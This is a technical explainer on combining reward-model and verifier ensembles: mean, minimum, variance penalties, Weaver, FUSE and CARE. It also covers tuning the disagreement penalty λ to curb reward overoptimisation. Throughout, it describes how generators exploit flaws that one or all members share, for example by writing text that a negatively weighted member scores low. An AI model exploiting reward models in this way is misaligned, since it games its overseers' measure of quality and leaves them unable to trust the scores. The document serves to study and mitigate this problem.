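| Minimum | Lowest score | At least one member doesn't overrate a bad response, and members rarely underrate a good one |
| Mean minus λ × variance | Average, less a charge for disagreement | Members disagree mainly when some of them overrate the response |
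| Mean minus standard deviation | Average, less a charge for disagreement | The same |

The mean is the most precise of these ways to combine scores when the members' errors are normally distributed and unrelated. With five members, the median's error variance is 43% higher. But every member affects the mean, however wrong that member is. If one member in five overrates a response by 3 points, the mean rises by 0.6. Coste and colleagues point out that averaging therefore doesn't stop a generator from exploiting a single faulty member.

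The minimum rule has no settings to tune, which has been described as a major advantage. But if even one reward model gives a good response a low score, the combined score is low too.

### Four responses, five members

Here are invented scores for four responses to one prompt. A is sound and D is the best. B and C are bad, but only one member scores B too highly, while all five score C too highly. The penalised mean uses λ = 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues used for best-of-n.

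| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 1.3 | 1.10 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| B: bad, fools one member | 4.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.30 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.39 | −0.05 |
| C: bad, fools every member | 1.6, 1.5, 1.7, 1.6, 1.6 | 1.60 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.60 | 1.54 |
| D: best, one member harsh | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 0.2 | 1.64 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.38 | 0.92 |

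The mean ranks B above A because one member's score of 4.0 for B outweighs the other four members' low scores. The other rules all rank A higher.

The minimum ranks A, and even B, above D because of D's one harsh score. The penalised mean with λ = 0.5 ranks D first, then A, then B, which is the right order. Subtracting the standard deviation puts A slightly ahead of D. Both penalties lower the combined score when one member's score is odd, whether it is too high or too low, so D is penalised for its harsh score even though the other four members agree that it's good.

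With C added, the mean still picks D, though only by 1.64 to 1.60, and the median picks it more clearly. The minimum and both penalised means pick C. These cautious rules favour responses on which the members agree, and the members agree most closely about C. But they all make the same error on C, and the scores alone aren't enough to detect it.

No value of λ ranks both pairs correctly, because the penalised mean ranks A above B only if λ is above 0.11, and D above C only if λ is below 0.08. The mean picks D, but it would have picked C if the harsh member had given D −0.1 instead of 0.2.

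The variance penalty can take the combined score below every member's score, as happens with B. It also depends on the scale of the scores. If we multiply all the scores by 3, the mean triples but the variance grows ninefold, and the penalised mean then ranks A above D. A λ chosen for one set of reward models therefore doesn't suit models whose scores have a different spread. A penalty based on the standard deviation avoids this rescaling problem, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the scores and multiplying them all by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

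Calibration can also change the winner. Suppose a score s corresponds to a probability σ(s) that the response is good. The score of 4.0 becomes 0.98, not much above the 0.88 for a score of 2.0, so the fooled member has less influence. A now correctly ranks above B, with a mean probability of 0.75 to B's 0.72. But the scale also compresses the high scores that D got from four members, and C now beats D by 0.83 to 0.81.

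### How the minimum changes as members are added

Adding members lowers the minimum even when the responses stay the same, because each new member is another chance of a low score. If the members' errors are unrelated and normally distributed, the minimum is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the true quality with two members, 0.85 with three, 1.16 with five and 1.49 with nine. The drop is smaller when errors are correlated, because errors that members share don't spread their scores apart. With an error correlation of 0.4, the average drop for five members is 0.90 standard deviations.

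In best-of-n, lowering every candidate's minimum score by the same amount doesn't change which one is chosen. But a verifier that accepts outputs whose minimum is above a threshold requires every member to score them above it, so the threshold has to change whenever the number of members does.

Suppose all right answers have the same true quality, and one member accepts 90% of them with a threshold 1.28 standard deviations below that quality. Five members with unrelated errors would unanimously accept only 59% at the same threshold. To get back to 90%, the threshold has to be 2.04 standard deviations below the true quality. This reduction of 0.76 is smaller than the 1.16 by which taking the minimum of five scores lowers the average score, because the acceptance rate depends on the lowest minimums. Real errors are neither unrelated nor exactly normal, so it's safer to score a few hundred labelled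 right answers with the new ensemble and set the threshold from the results.

Taking the minimum also penalizes some responses more than others. With five members, the minimum can be at most two standard deviations below the mean, and it reaches that limit when four members agree and the fifth is far lower. D, a good response that one member scored too low, is almost exactly this case, with a gap of 1.99 standard deviations. For B, a bad response that one member scored too high, the gap is only 0.59. Measured in standard deviations, the penalty is more than three times as large for the good response as for the bad one.

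A larger ensemble is also more likely to include at least one harsh score for a good response. If each member badly underrates 5% of good responses, independently of the others, at least one member does so on 23% of good responses in an ensemble of five, and on 37% in an ensemble of nine.

A possible compromise is to use the second-lowest score. This prevents one unusually low score from deciding the result, but it assumes that at least two members don't overrate a bad response. In the example, the second-lowest scores are 1.0 for A, 0.6 for B, 1.6 for C and 1.9 for D, so D wins.

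### Weighting votes by accuracy

All the rules so far treat the members as interchangeable, which is wasteful if some are much better than others. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had 33 public reward models and prompted judges pick from a generator's answers, and their success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points.

If the members vote yes or no, Bayes' rule gives the best weights, provided the votes are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an answer is right, one member's vote gives no further information about another's. As in the formula for verifier gain, let t be the share of right answers that a member accepts and f its false acceptance rate. We start with the log-odds that the generator is right, then add log(t/f) for each member that accepts and log[(1 − t)/(1 − f)] for each member that rejects.

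For a generator that is right 60% of the time, the starting log-odds are 0.41. An acceptance from a member with t = 90% and f = 30% adds 1.10. A rejection from a better member, with t = 90% and f = 10%, subtracts 2.20. The total is −0.69, so the answer has a one-in-three chance of being right.

Shared errors make these probabilities too extreme. In the previous section's example, four members all accept the same fifth of wrong answers. Applying Bayes' rule as if their errors were unrelated would give an answer that all four accept a 99% chance of being right, when the true figure is 83%.

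Calculating the weights also requires t and f for every member, and estimating these normally takes many labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that using weights fitted on a large labelled set raised the rate of choosing right answers by up to 11.2 percentage points over the plain mean. When they used labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

### Weaver: estimating accuracy from agreement

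Their method, Weaver, estimates most of these quantities without labels. It relies on the fact that two accurate members will tend to agree, because both follow the truth. Code each acceptance as +1 and each rejection as −1, and let a be the share of answers that are right. If the two members' errors are unrelated in the sense above, then

covariance of their votes = 4a(1 − a)(t₁ − f₁)(t₂ − f₂).

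Suppose half the answers are right, so 4a(1 − a) is 1. Members 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.48, members 1 and 3 have 0.32, and members 2 and 3 have 0.24. Multiplying the first two covariances and dividing by the third gives (t₁ − f₁)² = 0.64, so t₁ − f₁ is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 for member 2 and 0.4 for member 3. If member 1 accepts half of all answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones.

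The covariances would be the same if all three members were systematically wrong, with differences of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4. To rule this out, the method has to assume that most members are better than chance.

It also has to assume that the errors are unrelated. Suppose members 1 and 2 share some errors, which raises their covariance from 0.48 to 0.60. The estimates become 0.89, 0.67 and 0.36 instead of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The two members that share errors look better than they are and get too much weight, while the independent one gets too little, even though an ensemble needs members that make different mistakes.

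Weaver searches for the accuracies that best fit the covariances of all pairs at once, instead of solving for three members at a time. Before that, it uses labels for about 1% of the questions, often only five to ten, to estimate the generator's accuracy and set the thresholds that turn scores into votes. It also drops verifiers that accept almost everything or almost nothing.

These preparations improved accuracy considerably in two tests. In one, average accuracy rose from 79.0% with a threshold of 0.5 for every model to 87.5% with labels from 5% of the questions, and more labels brought no further gain. In the other, dropping the lopsided verifiers raised accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

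In the main test, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of maths, science and general exam questions. Weaver picked a right answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for taking the first answer. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%. A plain mean reached 69.1%, but it averaged the scores of just ten reward models from the top of a leaderboard, while Weaver could draw on all 33 verifiers.

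In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) reran Weaver's code on the same data and averaged all the verifiers. On the same four benchmarks, their plain mean was right about 82% of the time and Weaver about 86%. Learned weights therefore added 3 points rather than 19, and most of the published gap came from comparing different sets of verifiers. The way they rescaled the scores within each question may also have helped their mean. They also found typos in the original tables. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, their figure for Weaver is 64.1%, compared with 72.1% in the original.

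Saad-Falcon and Juravsky tried using Weaver for training in *Beyond Strict Verification*. They had a small model imitate Weaver's combined scores, used it to pair better answers with worse ones, and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the pairs. The training runs were unsuccessful, which they attribute to noise in the pairs. A verifier can be good enough to pick one answer from a hundred and still get many pairwise comparisons wrong.

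### FUSE: the same idea without labels

A low average correlation between verifiers' scores can hide a lot of dependence, because positive and negative correlations cancel in the average. Weaver reports an average of only about 0.03, which makes the assumption of unrelated errors look reasonable. But Lee and colleagues examined reward models' scores separately for right and wrong answers and found large correlations, some positive and some negative.

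FUSE is their attempt to reduce this dependence and to do without labels. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a threshold for each member so that the votes come as close as possible to unrelated errors within every group of three members.
2. Estimate each member's t and f from the votes, using the covariances of pairs and a similar statistic for groups of three. The second statistic makes it possible to estimate the generator's accuracy without labels.
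3. For every group of three members, calculate the probability that an answer is right, and average the results. With 33 members there are 5,456 groups.
4. Fit a logistic regression that uses the original scores to reproduce these averages, and pick the answer it rates highest.

The first step requires detecting related errors without knowing which answers are right. For members i, j and k, we divide the three-way statistic by the covariance of i and j. If errors are unrelated, the result depends only on k, so it should be the same for every i and j. If it varies, some members have related errors.

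A constant result doesn't prove that the errors are unrelated. Suppose every member votes based on whether an answer is convincing, with some random mistakes, and convincing answers are occasionally wrong. The votes then fit the model perfectly, with "convincing" in place of "right". FUSE can correct for errors that some members share, but not for errors like those on response C.

The table gives averages over five benchmarks, calculated from Lee and colleagues' reported results. A generator wrote 100 answers to each question, and each method picked one.

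| Method | Labels it needs | 70B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | None | 63.1% | 43.4% |
| Best single verifier | All, to identify it | 74.2% | 63.1% |
| Plain mean | None | 77.9% | 60.1% |
| Bayes' rule with unrelated errors | 5% of questions | 79.4% | 59.9% |
| Logistic regression | 5% of questions | 82.7% | 60.8% |
| Weaver | 5% of questions | 81.8% | 64.3% |
| FUSE | None | 81.9% | 64.4% |
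| Perfect verifier | All | 88.6% | 96.9% |

FUSE beat the plain mean by about 4 points with either generator and was level with Weaver. Its steps for dealing with related errors seem important, since an older algorithm that FUSE builds on, which assumes all members' errors are unrelated, did worse than the plain mean in seven of the ten settings.

Weighting helped much less than a perfect verifier would have. For 97% of the questions, at least one of the smaller generator's 100 answers was right, but no method picked a right answer for more than 65%.

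Labels can mislead if they come from the wrong questions. Lee and colleagues mixed 100 questions from each of the five benchmarks and gave Weaver labels from science questions only. With the smaller generator, Weaver was right 58.4% of the time, the plain mean 64.2% and FUSE 65.2%. Even with labels from all five benchmarks, Weaver scored 60.1%, below the plain mean's 63.0%. FUSE can be fitted separately on each question's answers, so a member's weight can vary with the kind of question.

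Combining scores improves accuracy less when the generator is stronger. On 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote 50 answers each and seven models scored them. The first answer was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 51.4% for the answer chosen by the plain mean, 51.2% for Weaver's choice and 54.3% for FUSE's. With this many questions, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so this is weak evidence that FUSE is better than taking the first answer.

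Nine verifiers had similar accuracy and nearly unrelated errors on 123 olympiad maths problems. The plain mean and FUSE both reached 63.8%, ahead of Weaver (62.1%) and logistic regression (60.2%). Equal weights are close to optimal in that situation, and estimating the weights only adds noise.

### CARE: modelling what the members share

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) instead model the shared errors directly. They assume that a few hidden factors influence many members' scores at once. One is true quality, and the others are confounders, such as length or a confident style.

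CARE-SVD, the version for numerical scores, inverts the covariance matrix of the members' scores. Each entry of the inverse measures how much two members' scores vary together after accounting for the other members. An algorithm then splits the inverse into two parts. One has only a few non-zero entries and captures links between particular members, such as two versions of the same model. The other captures the few factors that affect many members. CARE-SVD treats the strongest factor as quality and weights each member by how closely its scores follow it.

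A second version, CARE-Tensor, is for votes and preferences. It sorts the members into three groups whose votes are unrelated once we know the quality and the confounder, and it uses three-way statistics, as FUSE does. In its simplest form, there are four kinds of response, good or bad, each with or without the misleading feature, and the method estimates how each group scores each kind.

CARE therefore allows members to share errors, but it needs two other assumptions. First, quality has to be the strongest shared influence on their scores. If the scores vary more with length than with quality, CARE-SVD will treat length as quality and give the most weight to the members whose scores depend most on length. Search makes this more likely, because the surviving candidates tend to be similar in quality and to differ in how much they exploit the members. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small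 set of human ratings to identify the right factor when this assumption is in doubt.

Second, the confounder must affect the members in a different pattern from quality. The proof for numerical scores requires the two patterns to be orthogonal, or nearly so. They are orthogonal if multiplying the two factors' effects on each member and adding up the products gives zero. If quality raises every member's score equally, an orthogonal confounder must raise some members' scores and lower others'. If length also raises every member's score equally, it has the same pattern as quality, and no method can tell the two apart using only the scores.

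Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 judges of up to 14 billion parameters on 12 datasets. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical ratings, and its error was on average 17.4% lower than that of the plain mean. The largest improvement in the paper, 26.8%, is over taking the judges' most common rating, and the improvement over the mean on that dataset was 9%.

CARE-Tensor beat the plain mean on all six datasets of preferences and yes-or-no labels, by 1 to 13 percentage points. CARE-SVD did worse than the mean on three of the preference sets, and on one of them it was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the mean. One possible explanation is that the strongest shared factor was sometimes something other than quality.

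Two further tests are closer to the case of response C. In the first, Zhao and colleagues added a fake citation to responses, which changed the combined score by an average of 0.33 points on a ten-point scale with the mean and 0.23 with CARE-SVD. Adding emojis and formatting changed it by 0.51 and 0.38 points, respectively. In both cases, the change with CARE-SVD was about three quarters of the change with the mean.

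In the second test, the answers were empty phrases that trick many judges. Majority voting accepted the answer "Thought process:" 67.4% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never accepted it. For the answer "Solution", the rates were 55.8% for majority voting and 37.1% for CARE-Tensor. CARE can help when an exploit works better on some members than on others, because the difference shows up in their scores.

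### When equal weights are good enough

Learned weights help most when members differ widely in accuracy. If two members have unrelated errors and the second's typical error is 20% larger, the best weights reduce the error variance by only 3% compared with a plain average. If the second's typical error is twice as large, the reduction is 36%. The experiments with Weaver and FUSE used up to 33 verifiers of very uneven quality. A developer who has picked four good members has much less to gain from learned weights.

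Correlated errors can also produce negative weights. Suppose the second member's error is 1.5 times as large as the first's and the correlation is 0.8. The best weights are 1.24 for the first member and −0.24 for the second, because subtracting part of the second member's score cancels some of the error they share. This reduces the variance by only 5% compared with using the first member alone, and a generator trained against the combined score could raise it by writing text that the second member scores low. Restricting the weights to zero or above is safer.

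Learned weights are fitted to a particular set of outputs. As a generator trains against the ensemble, it gains most by exploiting the most heavily weighted members, which may then no longer deserve their weights. A developer with a few hundred labelled answers from the current generator can fit weights on half of them and compare the weighted score with the plain mean and the median on the other half. If the weighted score isn't clearly more accurate, the mean or median is the better choice.

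## Setting the penalty for disagreement

The penalised mean subtracts λ points from a response's average score for each unit of disagreement among the members. If λ is too low, a response that one member overrates can still win. If it's too high, a good response can lose because one member scored it too low. The best value depends on the scale of the scores, how extensively the system searches, and how much of the members' error shows up as disagreement.

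### What disagreement indicates

Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to agree when those comparisons provide enough information to determine how good a response is. When they don't, each model's score depends partly on chance factors, such as its random starting weights, so the scores spread out. A large spread therefore suggests that a response is unlike the training data and that its average score is unreliable.

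*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the reward model's output layer, which turns features into a score. The rest of the network learned those features from huge amounts of text, so they work on many kinds of input. The output layer learned only from the preference data, so its weights are poorly constrained for features that were rare in that data.

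Gleave and Irving found that disagreement can be only weakly related to error. Disagreement also can't reveal an error that every member makes.

### The case for pessimism

The idea for the penalty comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions. Because the agent can't try new actions, it can't find out that it has overrated one and correct its estimate. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means ranking actions by a cautious low estimate of their value. A generator searching against a fixed reward model has much the same problem, because the model's scores aren't corrected when it overrates an output.

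Let u(y) be an upper limit on the error in the score of response y, so that the quality of y is at least its score minus u(y). A pessimistic rule picks the response for which this lower limit is highest, and its pick falls short of the best response by at most twice the best response's u. If we pick by score alone, the shortfall can be as large as the best response's u plus our pick's u. Search tends to find picks with a very large u, so this second limit may be useless. Under pessimism, a bad response with a very uncertain score can't increase the limit on the shortfall, as long as u really is an upper limit on its error. An ensemble's disagreement is only a stand-in for u, and it's far too small for errors that the members share.

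*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) proves that best-of-n without such protection can get steadily worse as n grows. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on ordinary outputs. Best-of-n selects roughly from the top 1/n of scores. In the worst case, all the error sits in that fraction, so the typical error there is ε√n. A reward model that is off by 0.1 on ordinary outputs could be off by 1.0 on the outputs that best-of-100 selects.

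Whether this matters depends on the measure of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that best-of-n is optimal, up to constant factors, if the aim is to win comparisons rather than raise average quality. A win rate counts a disastrous response as one loss, the same as a slightly worse one. The case for a penalty is therefore stronger where disastrous responses would do serious harm.

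### What λ does to the worked example

Three of the responses from the previous section's example show the effect of λ.

| Response | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 1.10 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| B: bad, fools one member | 1.30 | 1.83 | 1.35 |
| D: best, one member harsh | 1.64 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

With a variance penalty, the bad response B beats A if λ is below 0.11, as shown in the previous section. λ also has an upper limit, because D's score of 1.64 − 0.52λ drops below A's score of 1.10 − 0.02λ when λ passes about 1.07. Any λ between 0.11 and 1.07 gives the right order of D, A, B.

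That range depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 3 shrinks it to between 0.04 and 0.36. If the penalty uses the standard deviation instead, the ranking is correct for λ between 0.17 and 0.93 on any scale.

The two penalties also treat small disagreements differently. B's variance is 91 times A's, while its standard deviation is less than ten times A's. A variance penalty therefore barely penalizes minor disagreement but heavily penalizes large outliers. A standard-deviation penalty puts relatively more weight on minor disagreement, which is often just noise.

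The penalty weight λ is hard to set because disagreement varies so much between ensembles. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports a median variance above 3.81 among ten reward models on every dataset tested, with values as high as 10. At λ = 0.5, a variance of 3.81 lowers a response's score by 1.9 points, enough to turn an even match into an 87% preference for the other response under the Bradley-Terry formula. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports variances from 3 to 14 for models trained on the same data. Some of this variance may come from arbitrary offsets in the members' scores, which is a reason to remove the offsets before setting λ.

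### A formula for λ

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose calculating λ from β, the weight of the KL penalty. They treat a response's score as a range of possible values and imagine an adversary who can make the low values more likely, but who pays β for each nat of change. The worst the adversary can do is to reduce the score to

−β · log[average of e^(−r/β)],

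where the average runs over the members' scores r. If β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the formula gives the mean. If β is close to zero, it gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives exactly the mean minus variance/(2β), so λ = 1/(2β). This choice also adjusts to the scale of the scores, provided that β does.

Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and the formula can give extreme values. A β of 0.01, common in the experiments below, gives a λ of 50, so a variance of 1 would lower the score by 50 points. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary's β and the generator's β serve different purposes and needn't be equal, but they set them equal for simplicity.

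Their analysis is more useful for spotting a variance penalty that has become too strong. The exact formula never gives a score below the lowest member's, but the variance version gives B such a score at any λ above 0.44. At β = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, B scores 0.84 under the exact formula and 0.39 under the variance version. The exact formula is a reasonable alternative if you want a score between the mean and the minimum, and at β = 1 it also ranks D first, then A, then B.

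Small ensembles also make the penalty noisy. With five members and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%, as Hahami and colleagues point out. On the same assumptions, the estimate will by chance be less than a quarter of the true variance for about 9% of responses. A search over many candidates will find such responses and penalize them too little.

Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection, that penalising each response separately is too pessimistic. Suppose some members score long responses higher and others score short ones higher. A long response is then penalised in case length is bad, and a short one in case length is good, although length can't be both. Their alternative, AdvPO, looks for the one set of output-layer weights, among those consistent with the preference data, that gives the generator's outputs the lowest average reward.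 It then trains the generator using the reward from those weights. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalising each response, and it needs only one reward model.

### The 2023 experiments

The main evidence for penalising disagreement comes from Coste and colleagues, who used models that are very small by current standards. The generator had 1.4 billion parameters and most of the reward models had 44 million, though some tests used reward models with 7 million or 1.3 billion. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers reversed 25% of the labels in the main experiments. The five reward models in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

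Best-of-n sampling used up to n = 12,500 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took around 700 GPU hours. All three rules (mean, minimum and penalised mean) improved the final gold score over the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, optimising the mean still led to overoptimisation, but optimising the minimum or the penalised mean with λ = 0.5 did not.

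Validation loss didn't show which single reward models were safe to search against. The model with the highest loss was not overoptimised, while others with lower losses were.

For reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues ran PPO for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong (β = 0.2). Under noisy labels, the mean did best with β = 0.1. Overoptimisation did not return for the ensembles when training was extended to 10,000 steps.

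They also tracked the members' disagreement during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the generator trained against the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained against the penalised mean with λ = 0.1. This difference is consistent with training on the mean pushing the generator towards responses that one member overrates. It doesn't show that the penalised generator's outputs were free of errors, because the penalty directly rewards low variance, and shared errors don't increase the variance.

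Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three and about as well as ensembles of five. Most reasonable values of λ worked well, and Coste and colleagues suggest tuning it may be unnecessary. That advice applies to their own reward models, which all had the same training and therefore similar score scales.

The sample answers suggest that the penalty reduced repetition but didn't fix factual errors. Asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, the generator trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The generators trained on the minimum and the penalised mean didn't repeat themselves, but both got the distance wrong, with one placing the airport 43 miles away and the other 70. Reward models this small probably couldn't check a distance, so disagreement between them wouldn't have exposed the error.

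### Why later studies found less

Later comparisons found smaller differences between the rules. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum was often no better than the mean. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules, using five ensemble members and 32 candidates, and found none clearly better than the mean. In *Reusing Embeddings* (2025), a plain average of ten reward models that needed little compute was enough to reproduce the main benefit of ensembles.

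The 2023 results look less one-sided when expressed as win rates. The table shows how often each rule's final output got a higher gold score than a single reward model's when the labels were noisy.

| Search method and member size | Mean | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500, 7M | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-12,500, 44M | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-12,500, 1.3B | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7M | 50.8% | 59.0% |
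| PPO, 1.3B | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Penalizing disagreement scored 0.4 to 3.6 points higher than taking the mean in best-of-n, and about 7 or 8 points higher in PPO. With 44-million-parameter members in best-of-n, taking the minimum reached 58.3%, level with the other two rules. A rule that mainly prevents a few very bad outputs can raise the average gold score a good deal while barely changing the win rate, which may be what happened here.

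Four differences between the studies could explain most of the rest.

Best-of-32 sampling moves the output about 2.5 nats from the generator's ordinary behaviour, compared with 8.4 for best-of-12,500. If each of five members grossly overrates one response in 1,000, independently of the others, a set of 32 candidates has a 15% chance of containing at least one that some member grossly overrates, while a set of 12,500 contains about 62. The mean's sensitivity to one member's gross error therefore rarely matters at n = 32.

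**Label noise.** Reward models can memorise reversed labels, and ensemble members that memorise them differently will disagree. Cleaner labels leave less of this error for a penalty to reduce. In the 2023 test with clean labels, optimising the ensemble's mean score did not lead to overoptimisation.

Coste and colleagues reversed synthetic labels at random, so the noise didn't favour any particular kind of response. Human raters also make systematic mistakes. Every member of the ensemble learns these, so no penalty for disagreement can remove them. The synthetic test therefore probably makes the penalty look more useful than it would be with human labels.

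Ensemble members from different pretraining runs make less similar errors, so averaging alone removes more of the error and leaves less for a penalty to correct. Members from different model families may also have different scales and offsets, which distort the penalty unless they are corrected.

These explanations are plausible, but no experiment has varied all four factors separately. On current evidence, the mean score is a sensible default for best-of-n with a modest n, and a disagreement penalty is worth testing for heavy search or reinforcement learning.

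### Newer experiments with pessimistic selection

Recent work on pessimism mostly achieves caution without an ensemble. Huang and colleagues modified best-of-n to pick at random among the responses scoring above a cutoff, rather than always returning the top one. Each response's probability is proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1.5, two responses scoring 3.0 and 2.0 would have chances of 75% and 25%. A setting limits how much any response's probability can rise, so drawing more candidates doesn't keep increasing the method's reliance on extreme scores.

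The test of the pessimistic method used Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and 8,192 responses to each question. With the weakest of four reward models, ordinary best-of-n lowered accuracy on grade-school maths by 5.6% compared with a single response, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. Across four reward models and three tasks, the pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of 12 cases, but many of the differences were not statistically significant, even with the method at its best setting. With one of the better reward models, ordinary best-of-n was slightly ahead on all three tasks.

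Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report the newest experiment with an explicit penalty in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the generator's ordinary responses to maths questions. The network predicts badly on unusual responses, so its prediction error can serve as the measure of uncertainty. Training it requires prompts but no quality labels. The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and each method chose among n responses, with n up to 512. The table gives each method's best accuracy at any n and its accuracy at n = 512.

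| Task | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On grade-school maths, the penalty prevented most of the fall and also raised the peak. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the score and picking the most typical response worked best, apparently because the reward model was so misleading that any weight on its score did harm. If the penalty alone beats the penalised score on labelled data, no λ will fix the reward model, and a better one is needed.

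Yu and colleagues standardised the scores and the uncertainties before combining them, then varied the weight on the penalty. Accuracy at n = 512 on grade-school maths rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 72.5% at a weight of 0.2, 76.0% at 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8, then fell to 79.8% with the penalty alone. The penalty-only setting implies that the two weights add up to 1, so a weight of 0.8 on the penalty leaves 0.2 for the score. That is equivalent to λ = 4 in the penalised mean, applied to standardised scores and uncertainties, and a weight of 0.6 is equivalent to λ = 1.5.

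The kind of uncertainty mattered more than the exact weight. When the small network learned to predict a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A larger predictor that fitted the features more closely also did slightly worse, apparently because it predicted unusual responses too well.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one published example, the penalty moved a wrong answer from near the top of 1,000 by reward to 996th, but that answer also lacked the required format for the final answer. A penalty that favours typical responses would favour correctly formatted ones whether or not their reasoning was sound. The results also come mainly from one small, older reward model, and they don't show how well a penalty based on ensemble disagreement would work.

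### A tuning procedure

For best-of-n, tuning λ takes little compute because the members have to score each response only once. A developer can then recalculate the winner for any λ from those scores.

1. Take several hundred prompts from the intended use and have the generator write as many responses to each as the real system will use.
2. Score every response with every member, and put the scores on a common scale as described in the previous section.
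3. For each prompt, calculate the standard deviation of the responses' mean scores and divide it by the standard deviation of their variances. Call the median result over all prompts λ₀. At this value, the penalty and the mean have about equal influence on the ranking. In the worked example with A, B and D, λ₀ is 0.22/0.76, or 0.29.
4. Try λ values of 0, λ₀/4, λ₀/2, λ₀, 2λ₀ and 4λ₀, and include the minimum for comparison. For a standard-deviation penalty, replace the variances in step 3 with standard deviations.
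5. Judge the winners with an anchor, such as a test suite or careful human raters. Different values of λ will often pick the same response, which saves labels.
6. Choose λ on half of the prompts and check it on the other half.

The most informative plot shows true quality against n, with one curve for each λ. The same responses can be used for every n. If a prompt has N responses ranked from worst to best by combined score, the response at rank i has the highest score in a random draw of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C counts combinations. With three responses and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Weighting each response's true quality by its probability and adding the results gives the expected quality at that n. Coste and colleagues drew their curves this way. This method requires the true quality of every response, so it is better suited to tasks scored by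 test suites than to those scored by human raters.

A second plot should show the members' disagreement on the winners against λ. Together the two plots reveal most bad settings:

| What to check | Penalty too weak | Penalty too strong |
|---|---|---|
| True quality as n grows | Rises, then falls | Lower than the plain mean's, even at small n |
| Disagreement on the winners | Much higher than on ordinary responses | Much lower than on ordinary responses |
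| Members' scores for the winners | One member far above the rest | Nearly identical and mediocre |
| Good responses that lost | Lost to a response that fooled one member | Lost because of one harsh score |
| Combined scores | Almost equal to the mean | Often below the lowest member's score |

If true quality falls as n grows but the members agree about the winners, they share an error, and raising λ will make the problem worse.

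Small differences in results between λ values are usually not worth acting on. Suppose two values lead to the selection of responses of different quality on 60 prompts, and the first value gives the better response on 36. A split of 36 to 24 could easily be chance, whereas 40 to 20 would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference. When the results don't clearly favor either value, the smaller λ is safer because it relies less on a noisy variance estimate.

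Reinforcement learning needs a separate test of λ, because it pushes the generator further than best-of-n does and because λ interacts with β. A developer can start with the best-of-n value of λ and a small β, then try halving and doubling each in short runs, using the anchor to judge outputs from several checkpoints. If a KL penalty alone does as well as the ensemble with a penalty, the extra members aren't worth including.

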